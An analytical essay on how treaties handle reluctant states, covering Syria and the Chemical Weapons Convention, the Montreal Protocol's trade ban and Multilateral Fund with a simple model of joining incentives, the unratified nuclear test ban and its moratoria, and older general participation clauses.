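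Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation shipped them out in 2014, and specialists destroyed them aboard an American ship and at plants in several countries.

The declaration was incomplete. Syria had listed 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in 2017. Syria and Russia denied such findings. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained.

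The inspectors made little progress until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave them access to sites they had never been able to visit. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and Syria's representative also reported ingredients for sarin. In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production plant, two storage sites and hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

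The executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete a set of measures first, but SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that 19 of 26 questions about the country's declaration were still open. The council relied instead on what it called a "significant change in circumstances". This was a sensible reward for cooperation, but a future suspended government could hope for similar leniency as a result.

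In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such confirmation in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty casings, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In early November inspectors found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. At the UN in September, Russia's ambassador still questioned the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

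Lack of money may now slow the work more than lack of access does. Members had not paid about €20 million of the OPCW's 2026 budget, roughly a quarter of the total, and its director-general told all divisions to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* singles out the United States for paying late.

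### What accession under threat achieved

The threat of an attack led Syria to join the Convention within three weeks, after thirteen years of trade limits had failed to do so. As a result, 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were removed from a country at war, where the Islamic State, which used mustard gas of its own, might have captured some of them. A limited air strike could not have safely eliminated the chemicals, because bombing a store of nerve agent may spread it.

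But the threat worked only while Assad believed in it. Once Syria had joined the convention, the danger of a military strike receded, and the inspectors depended on his government to tell them where to look. He could give up the stock that other countries already knew about and keep some of the rest. The United States struck Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, but only after further chemical attacks.

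Syria joined the convention under threat and gave up a large part of its arsenal in 2014, but it began to reveal the rest only after its government changed. Because Syria was a member, the OPCW had spent a decade recording gaps in its account. When a willing government took over, inspectors already had a list of questions and a legal right to visit.

### Permitted uses and late destruction

The convention exempts certain uses of toxic chemicals for every party. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A party may therefore make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, but it may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes.

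Chlorine shows both the benefit and the drawback of defining weapons by purpose. It is on none of the convention's schedules because countries need it to treat water. Syria could lawfully own chlorine after 2013 and broke the convention only by putting it in bombs, which inspectors counting stocks could hardly have prevented.

The convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas but bans armies from using them "as a method of warfare". Without this exemption, many governments would probably have stayed out of the convention, since their police rely on tear gas. The ban on battlefield use helps prevent escalation, because soldiers exposed to gas cannot easily tell whether it is deadly and may respond with something worse.

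The boundary between the two uses is open to dispute. When the Senate approved the convention, it listed situations in which American forces could still use riot-control agents, including some peacekeeping operations. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate also forbade the president to change a 1975 order that lets troops use these agents in war for certain defensive purposes, such as rescues. The convention bans reservations to its articles, so the United States presented its position as an understanding of the rule. In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accused Russia of systematically using riot-control agents against Ukrainian forces. Russia denies using banned chemicals in Ukraine.

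The largest possessors also received more time. Parties had until April 2007 to destroy their weapons, and the convention allowed an extension of up to five years. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, with nearly 28,000, both received the full extension and missed the new deadline. Russia had been short of money, and American communities had fought plans to burn the weapons near their homes. In December 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to let the late states finish under closer reporting requirements. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

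The United States therefore took 26 years to do what the convention had required in ten. The delay did less harm than it might have, and the parties could tolerate it, because inspectors were measuring the stocks as they shrank and neither country could lawfully use what remained.

### The states still outside

Four UN members remain outside the convention. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed.

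Egypt says it will not join the convention until Israel joins the NPT. Several other Arab states took the same position in 1993 but later gave it up. Israel cites regional threats and the use of chemical weapons in the region as reasons for staying out. Syria's accession in 2013 seemed to weaken that argument, but the discovery that Assad had hidden part of his arsenal gives Israel a reason to doubt that a hostile neighbour's membership would protect it.

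North Korea denies having chemical weapons and has given little public explanation for staying out. South Korea has estimated the North's stock at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. UN sanctions already restrict North Korea's trade so severely that the convention's limits can add little. South Sudan has said that it intends to join, so it seems to have stayed out because of limited administrative capacity and years of conflict.

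Egypt, Israel and North Korea have accepted the loss of Schedule 2 trade for more than 25 years. They value the security or bargaining power they see in staying out of the convention more than that trade.

### Taiwan cannot join

Taiwan is a different kind of outsider because it cannot join the convention. Only states can join, and they do so by filing documents with the UN Secretary-General. Since 1971 the UN has recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative, so the Secretary-General would not accept documents from Taiwan.

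Taiwan has a large chemical industry, would like to join the convention and says that it follows the rules voluntarily. The trade limits, which are meant to encourage governments to join, penalise it anyway. *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows trade in those chemicals only with parties, with a few exceptions, none of which is for non-parties that comply voluntarily. An exporting government could instead treat Taiwan as part of China, which is a party, but Beijing does not control Taiwan's factories and cannot open them to inspectors.

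The nuclear rules deal with Taiwan better. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. The IAEA stopped treating Taiwan as a member after it lost the seat, but inspections continued under a 1971 agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. The United States could insist on inspections because it supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and protected the island militarily. It also pressed Taiwan to abandon secret work related to nuclear weapons in the 1970s and again in 1988. Beijing has tolerated the arrangement, and the agency reports on the island as "Taiwan, China".

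The OPCW has no such agreement with Taiwan. China joined the nuclear agency in 1984, after inspections in Taiwan were well established. But it has belonged to the OPCW from the start and could oppose any arrangement that seemed to treat Taiwan as a state. A clause allowing trade with outsiders that prove their compliance, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, might have reduced the problem, but someone would still have had to inspect Taiwan's plants.

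## The Montreal Protocol's trade ban, grace period and exempted uses

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty, but it is worth comparing with arms-control treaties because it used trade penalties, extra time to comply and exemptions to deal with reluctant states, and every state eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories, damage the layer wherever in the world they escape. The original text required parties to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze production and consumption of three halons, which are used to fight fires. The parties later agreed to phase out these chemicals completely and added others to the protocol. It entered into force in January 1989 and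 achieved universal ratification in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) current text of *Article 4* requires parties to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. The 1987 version, also published by UNEP, barred only developing countries from exporting to non-parties. Rich parties could still do so, but from 1993 those sales would count towards their consumption limits, which gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join.

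The ban was supposed to widen in stages, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. The second stage covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A list of these took effect in May 1992, and parties had a year to stop importing them from non-parties. The third stage would have covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the protocol's expert panel advised that detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive in some goods and impossible in others, and the parties dropped the third stage.

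South Korea is the best-known example of a state that the trade rules influenced. It was making a growing share of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets, so it joined in 1992. Much of that threat came from the third stage, which the parties abandoned in 1993, so South Korea may have joined partly because of an unenforceable ban.

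Article 4 also lets parties trade with an outsider as if it were a member, provided a meeting of the parties finds that the outsider fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to show it. The outsider must also follow Article 4 itself, which means refusing to trade with other outsiders. A government that objects to membership but accepts the limits can therefore keep its trade, an option Taiwan does not have under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

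This clause also makes the ban easier to defend under World Trade Organization rules, which generally require a member to treat all other members' goods alike. The parties can say that they are penalising a state's conduct, whatever its legal status. The OECD found that no trade dispute between parties had arisen by 1997. By then only 24 states had still not joined. Together they had about 120 million people, and none was a significant producer.

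Parties must also treat another party as a non-party for a chemical added by a later amendment if that party has not accepted the controls on it. Amendments bind only the states that ratify them, and in 1997 only 72 of the protocol's 163 parties had ratified the amendment agreed in Copenhagen in 1992.

Negotiators later disagreed about what the trade ban was for. According to Duncan Brack, some thought its main aim was to bring in more states. Others thought it was mainly meant to stop factories from moving to countries outside the protocol, and saw wider membership as a side effect.

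### Extra time and money for developing countries

Article 5 gave a developing country ten more years to meet each limit if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. The gap later grew for CFCs, because rich countries brought their deadline forward to the end of 1995 while developing countries had until 2010.

Some countries increased their consumption during the grace period. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons rose from 46,600 to 90,900 tons, weighted by the damage each chemical does, and India's almost tripled from a much lower level. But the European Union's consumption fell by about 303,000 tons over the same period, nearly seven times China's increase. The delay was tolerable because the countries granted it had started from low levels.

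The delay also had side effects. With CFCs still legal in some countries, smugglers could disguise new supplies as recycled ones, and by 1997 illegal trade had reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology.

Despite the trade ban and the grace period, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the parties met in London in 1990. India and China said they would join only if they received enough financial help. The parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. Rich countries contribute according to the scale used for UN dues. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects.

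The Fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership in the protocol rose quickly after the London meeting. Contributions to the Fund had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, and it is still operating. In May 2026, a task force of the protocol's expert panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reported on the Fund's next round of funding (TEAP, 2026).

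### Exemptions for essential and critical uses

After the 1995 deadline, rich countries could still make or import small amounts of CFCs for essential uses that the parties had approved, mostly in medicine and laboratories. The parties reviewed these exemptions periodically. They used a similar system, on a much larger scale, for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting.

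Rich countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by January 2005, and developing countries by January 2015. A government that still needed some could nominate a "critical use", usually for one crop in one year. It had to show that no alternative was technically and economically feasible and that existing stocks could not meet the need. A committee of experts assessed each request, and the parties then decided how much to allow.

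TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows how far the exemption shrank. For 2005, governments submitted more than 140 nominations totalling 18,700 tonnes, and the parties approved about 16,000. Approvals fell to 3,572 tonnes for 2010 and 484 for 2014. Requests rose briefly in 2015, when the developing countries' deadline arrived, then fell again. The only request for 2025 was Canada's, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The parties approved it in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which records Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026.

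Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that rich countries had obtained extensions on the ground that methyl bromide had no economically viable substitute. In its first year, the exemption must have looked like a way around the deadline, but it applied to a specific use and had to be renewed, so a government had to justify it again as alternatives improved. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for five nuclear arsenals has no such renewal requirement.

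The official figures leave out some methyl bromide. TEAP estimated that unreported stocks might amount to about 1,000 tonnes, and some users may have drawn on these instead of changing their methods. The phase-out also exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipment (Government of Canada, 2024), and these uses do not need annual approval.

### How many parties make joining worthwhile?

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat of trade restrictions gave states a strong incentive to join the Montreal Protocol. A simple model based on his argument, with invented numbers, shows how this could work.

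Suppose that joining costs a state c, and that its own cuts return a benefit b to it, with b smaller than c. It benefits from other states' cuts whether it joins or not, so these do not affect its choice. Without a trade ban it does better by free-riding. Now suppose that an outsider loses t in trade for each of the k states that have joined. Staying out costs it tk, while joining costs it c − b on balance. It gains by joining when

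tk > c − b

With c = 10, b = 2 and t = 0.2, the threshold is 8 ÷ 0.2, or 40 parties. If there are 30 parties, an outsider loses 6 in trade, which is less than the 8 it would lose by joining. If there are 50, it loses 10 in trade and is better off joining. Every new party increases the penalty for those still outside, which the OECD calls an "accelerator factor". A treaty with more than 40 parties therefore tends to grow until every state has joined, while one with fewer tends to lose members.

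Getting to 40 is difficult because no government wants to be among the first few to pay. A rule on entry into force can solve this. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when 42 states have ratified it. A government that ratifies early pays nothing while it waits. Once the treaty starts, each party has 41 partners, so leaving would save it 8 but cost it 8.2 in trade. If the rule required only ten ratifications, a party that left would lose just 1.8 in trade, and the first members would be tempted to leave. If the required number were very high, a small group could stop the treaty from ever starting.

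In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett recommended a minimum number of ratifications for some climate agreements and suggested that it might be combined with a minimum share of the regulated activity. The Montreal Protocol used both, requiring eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Eleven is far fewer than the model's 40, but the model treats all states as equal trading partners. Losing the American and European markets would hurt an exporter like South Korea far more than losing forty small ones.

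The model also leaves out what the ban costs the parties, who lose their own trade with outsiders. Suppose a party loses s for each outsider, in a world of 191 states. A state that joins k others then faces 190 − k outsiders, so it gains by joining when

tk > c − b + s(190 − k)

If s is 0.05, the threshold rises from 40 to 70 parties. At that point an outsider loses 14 in trade, and a state that joins has a net loss of 8, plus 6 in lost trade with the remaining 120 outsiders. If s is 0.2, the ban hurts both sides equally and the threshold is 115, so a treaty that took effect at 42 parties would start much too early.

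The cost to parties of restricting trade also affects whether outsiders believe the threat. Barrett points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. He thinks the Montreal ban was credible because its parties worried about "leakage", the movement of production to countries without limits. The ban protected the parties' own industries, which would have offset much of the cost of imposing it.

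Barrett also writes that the trade restrictions never had to be imposed, which seems too strong because the import ban took effect in January 1990, when most developing countries were still outside the protocol. But no large producer stayed out for long after that.

The Multilateral Fund lowers the threshold by reducing c. If the Fund pays 6 of the 10 that joining costs, the state loses only 2 on balance, and ten parties are enough in the simpler version of the model. In the Policy Exchange pamphlet, Barrett argues that the money ensured developing countries lost nothing by joining, and that the trade ban meant they would lose by staying out. He adds that the money made the threat of a trade ban fairer.

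### Did cheap substitutes do most of the work?

Perhaps states joined because giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. In the model, if a state's cost of giving up CFCs (c) falls below its own benefit from doing so (b), it gains by joining even if no other state does, and the trade ban is unnecessary.

There is good evidence for this. In October 1986, almost a year before governments agreed on the protocol, DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments redesigned its production and cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year, and cheaper propellants in spray cans saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", partly because the companies that made CFCs were well placed to make their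 replacements. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) calls the case "remarkably particular".

But few people expected this in 1987. American industries all argued that they had no affordable alternatives. DuPont's forecast also depended on "appropriate incentives", which the treaty provided because it would close the market for CFCs, so the low cost was partly a result of the protocol. Substitutes were also not cheap for everyone. Smuggling was profitable because owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still found CFCs cheaper, and South Korea's first estimates of its costs were far above what it could expect from the Fund. India and China might have been bargaining when they demanded money, but they stayed out until they were offered it.

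Methyl bromide provides a rough test of the trade rules, because it was covered by the same treaty but was harder to replace than CFCs. The parties stayed in the protocol, but they allowed themselves about 16,000 tonnes for 2005, when rich countries were supposed to have given it up. The trade rules could keep a state in the treaty without making it stop on time. Cheap substitutes are probably the main reason rich countries gave up CFCs so quickly, while the trade ban and the Fund better explain why reluctant states joined. The ban and the Fund began within a year of each other, and the OECD considered it impossible to separate their effects.

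### What changes when the treaty limits a weapon

In the model, a state's decision depends only on how many others have joined, but a state deciding whether to give up a weapon also cares which ones have. India's security depends on what China and Pakistan do, and a hundred small states joining a nuclear treaty would not change that. If a rival stays out, disarming may make a state less safe, so b can be negative and c can be very large.

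Trade penalties in arms treaties are also likely to be smaller. Few states earn much by exporting a banned weapon, so the parties have to restrict related civilian goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on these goods have not led Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join. Substitutes can be harder to find too, as the Pentagon's long search for an alternative to landmines suggests.

A grace period is riskier for weapons than for ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone layer could tolerate ten more years of CFCs from Chinese refrigerators, but a state that keeps a weapon for ten more years can use it at any time, and its rivals must plan for that. A standing fund that pays states to comply might also encourage a government to start a weapons programme so that others would pay it to stop. One-off payments can work, as when Ukraine gave up its warheads partly in exchange for reactor fuel.

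Weapons are also easier to hide than an industry that sells to the public. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the treaty banning them, until defectors exposed the programme. A weapons treaty could still offer normal trade to non-signatories that obey its rules, but it would need inspectors, because the non-signatories' own data would not be enough.

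## How holdouts keep the nuclear test ban from entering into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids its parties to set off any nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or civilian purposes. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, space and under water, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified the 1996 treaty, more than have joined the landmine ban. It has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine of them have not.

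### Why the treaty names 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it. The list covers the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The negotiators counted the members as of 18 June 1996, the day after the Conference admitted 23 new ones, including Israel and North Korea.

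Having a reactor was a rough sign that a state might be able to build a bomb. Russia, China and Britain insisted that the treaty should not enter into force without India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or could soon make them. A list of just these three and the five recognised nuclear powers would have singled out the three, and might have seemed to accept them as nuclear-armed states. Using reactors as the criterion let negotiators include all eight without saying why. It also brought in states that nobody was worried about, such as Colombia, which had one small research reactor and did not ratify until 2008.

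The rule reassured each nuclear power that it would not have to stop testing while a rival could still test. It also suited governments that wanted credit for signing but were in no hurry to be bound.

China also asked for an exemption, which would have let it use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, and held out until the last stage of the talks. Under the compromise described in ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a future review conference can consider such explosions only if every party agrees. The parties would then have to amend the treaty, again by consensus. China accepted this, although it is very unlikely ever to lead to a permitted explosion. A face-saving clause could satisfy China because no state was running such a programme in 1996, but it would not have satisfied the United States in the landmine talks, where the military had a stockpile it wanted to keep.

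### India's objection

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, but it wanted the treaty to lead to disarmament. In January 1996 it submitted three papers that linked the treaty's preamble and its entry into force to a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. It also wanted a wider ban, because the draft prohibited only explosions. The nuclear powers could still improve their weapons with computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

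The United States, Britain and France refused to make curbing weapons development an aim of the treaty, though they let the preamble describe it as a result. ACRONYM argues that India weakened the non-aligned states' bargaining position by refusing to join their common proposals and negotiating only with the five nuclear powers.

In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the treaty and withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network. The chairman's draft of 28 June then made India's ratification a condition of entry into force. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said in late August that this condition denied India "its sovereign right of exercising consent" and contained "an element of implied coercion", according to a press summary by the United Nations (1996). India had proposed copying the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have let the treaty enter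 into force without India. The negotiators refused, and Shah said they had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

The argument about consent is legally weak. Being listed among the states whose ratification is needed for the treaty to enter into force put no duty on India, which could refuse to ratify and remain unbound. The fear of coercion had more basis. If the treaty is not in force three years after opening for signature, Article XIV lets the states that have ratified it hold a conference on how to speed up ratification, using measures "consistent with international law". India worried that these might include sanctions. In practice, the conferences have mostly issued appeals.

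The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, said that India was the only one of the 44 states to object to the rule and that its real motive was to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, according to a 1996 press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. India's 1998 nuclear tests support his claim about its motive, but Shah was right that the rule would give too many states a veto.

In August 1996, India used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to block the treaty text. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement, calls this unusual because the Conference normally adopted the treaties it negotiated. The vote bypassed India's objection to the text, but India could still keep the treaty from entering into force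 under Article XIV. Removing that power would have meant reopening a bargain that Russia, China and Britain had insisted on.

### The nine missing states

Six of the nine holdouts have signed the treaty: the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives the same breakdown. The six signatories have only a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

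The United States signed the treaty on the first day, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests, or that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. The Biden administration formally reversed that position, but this had no practical effect, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

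Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. It remains a signatory. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Because it was not, Russia needed only a domestic law and a notice to the UN.

*Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that Tonga signed and ratified the treaty in July 2026. Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect. The most recent of the 44 to ratify was Indonesia, in 2012. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, so the number that have ratified fell from 36 to 35.

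Article XIV should make ratifying the test ban fairly safe for a state whose rival has not ratified. If Pakistan ratified tomorrow, for example, it would not be bound until India had ratified too. But Pakistan would give up some bargaining power and receive nothing from India in return, so it has little reason to ratify first. Egypt has a similar reason to wait for Israel.

### A list or a number

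Most of the other treaties discussed so far needed only a set number of ratifications, from any states.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions ban | Any 30 | December 2008 | August 2010 |
| Landmine ban | Any 40 | December 1997 | March 1999 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Any 50 | September 2017 | January 2021 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
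| NPT | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | Any 11 with two-thirds of world consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it is to get every state on a long list to ratify. Suppose each of the 44 states has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within twenty years, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10 per cent. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance, the treaty would fail to enter into force about a third of the time. In practice the decisions are not independent, because governments watch one another, and an American ratification might well lead China to ratify. But one firm refusal is enough to stop the treaty, whereas the Chemical Weapons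 Convention could have entered into force with well over a hundred states outside it.

The chemical weapons rule risked starting the convention without the United States and Russia, which held the largest stocks. Neither had ratified when the 65th state did so in October 1996. The approaching start date put pressure on the US Senate to approve the convention in 1997. The senators who voted on the test ban two years later faced no such deadline, and they knew that the treaty could not start without the United States.

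Under the numerical threshold India proposed, the test ban would probably have entered into force by 2001. It would have bound Britain and France, and perhaps Russia, though Russia might not have ratified if that had meant giving up testing before the United States and China did. The treaty would have taken effect sooner, but possibly with fewer of the states that mattered.

The NPT's rule for entry into force was a compromise that named only three states, all of which had negotiated the text and wanted the treaty. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America instead set demanding conditions, including ratification by every state in the region, but let each state waive them for itself. It entered into force in 1969 for the states that had done so. Brazil ratified early without a waiver and was not bound until 1994, after it had settled its nuclear rivalry with Argentina. A similar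 waiver in the test ban would have let most of its supporters bring it into force among themselves while keeping the assurance that cautious states wanted.

### What works without entry into force

A Preparatory Commission in Vienna has been building the treaty's monitoring network since 1997. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are operating, according to Kommersant. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

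On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. A party that suspects a test will then be able to request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which will go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. For now, that council does not exist, and no state has a duty to admit inspectors. The Commission can only rehearse inspections, as it did in large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

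In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion that day, probably muffled by a large underground cavity. HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”* reports that American officials put the yield at ten tonnes of TNT. China called the charge "outright lies".

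Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But he said its monitors can only observe explosions of about 500 tonnes or more (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images.

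Yeaw concluded that a treaty whose monitors miss such tests is "basically a fig leaf". He is right that the monitors can miss very small explosions, but that is also a reason for inspections, which the United States and China are both helping to prevent by not ratifying the treaty. Inspectors might still have found nothing conclusive after such a small explosion, and China could have tried to win enough votes on the council to block the inspection.

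### How firm are the test moratoria?

A moratorium is a government's voluntary promise to suspend testing. All five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia and the United States, have declared moratoria, as have India and Pakistan. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. North Korea carried out the last confirmed test, on 3 September 2017. In January 2026, the time since that test became the longest period without a known nuclear explosion since 1945, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026).

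This restraint has lasted partly because it suits the United States. By Lendon's figures, the country has carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45, and it can use the results in its computer models. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would help those countries catch up.

On 30 October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*. A week later, Putin told officials to draw up proposals on whether Russia should begin preparing for its own tests. Yeaw said in February that the United States would not return to huge explosions in the atmosphere but would match what he said Russia and China were doing in secret, though he gave no date.

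Russia says it will keep its moratorium on nuclear tests unless another country tests first. In September 2026 its foreign ministry called American talk of test preparations a threat to the moratorium, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, said it was "too optimistic" to rule out new tests altogether, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026).

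The US activity disclosed that autumn was more cautious than the rhetoric. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The experiment did not violate any moratorium on nuclear testing.

The moratoria have lasted, but they are weak commitments. Each government makes its restraint depend on what others do and can change its policy without notice. The greatest danger is probably a dispute about very small tests. If the United States believes that China and Russia have already tested, it can call its own test a response, while they can call it the first breach. Without inspections, there is no agreed way to find out who is right. A paper for the 2025 conference on the treaty's entry into force, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), urged states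 to keep their moratoria but stressed that only the treaty could make the restraint permanent and legally binding.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had a chance to strengthen the moratoria when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that their joint declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that they announced no arms-control talks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the main points as UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and a statement against nuclear war. A promise not to test would have committed Russia and China only to what they say they are already doing.

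## Early treaties whose duties lapse if outsiders do not share them

Several older treaties took effect among the states that joined, but released them from some or all of their duties if an outsider entered a war or built ships beyond the agreed limits. This reassured cautious states in a different way from the test ban, which has never taken effect because its negotiators promised some cautious states that it would not start without their rivals.

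### The general participation clause

The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 drew up conventions on the conduct of war, including the treatment of prisoners and of occupied territory. Most of the 1907 conventions contained a general participation clause. Under Article 2 of *Laws and Customs of War on Land (Hague, IV)* (1907), which entered into force in January 1910, the rules apply only between parties, and only if every state fighting in the war is a party. The 1899 version had much the same effect, since its rules stopped binding anyone once a non-party joined either side.

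If nine parties and one non-party fought in the same war, the clause freed the nine from their duties towards one another as well as towards the non-party, which had no duties under the convention. This made some sense because allies often fight side by side. If a state faced two allied armies and only one of them was bound, its soldiers could hardly apply different rules to each, and the bound army could leave the forbidden acts to its ally.

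The Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had a similar clause, which one small country triggered in the First World War. Montenegro, a Balkan kingdom that entered the war in August 1914, was not a party to the Convention. According to the legal scholar Toman, this meant that in strict law the Convention could not apply in the conflict at all. Most governments still seem to have treated it as binding, so they probably valued the rules more than the freedom to drop them.

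After the Second World War, defendants at Nuremberg argued that the 1907 rules had not applied because several of the states at war were not parties. The tribunal held that it did not need to decide this, since by 1939 the rules had become customary law. Governments had already begun to abandon the clause. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war kept its parties bound to one another even if a non-party joined the fighting, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 do the same.

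### The Geneva Protocol as a ban on first use

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 forbids the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not making or storing them. It has no general participation clause, but many states added a similar condition by reservation. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) records that some kept the right to use these weapons against non-parties, or against a coalition that included one. Some also kept the right to retaliate if a party broke the ban first.

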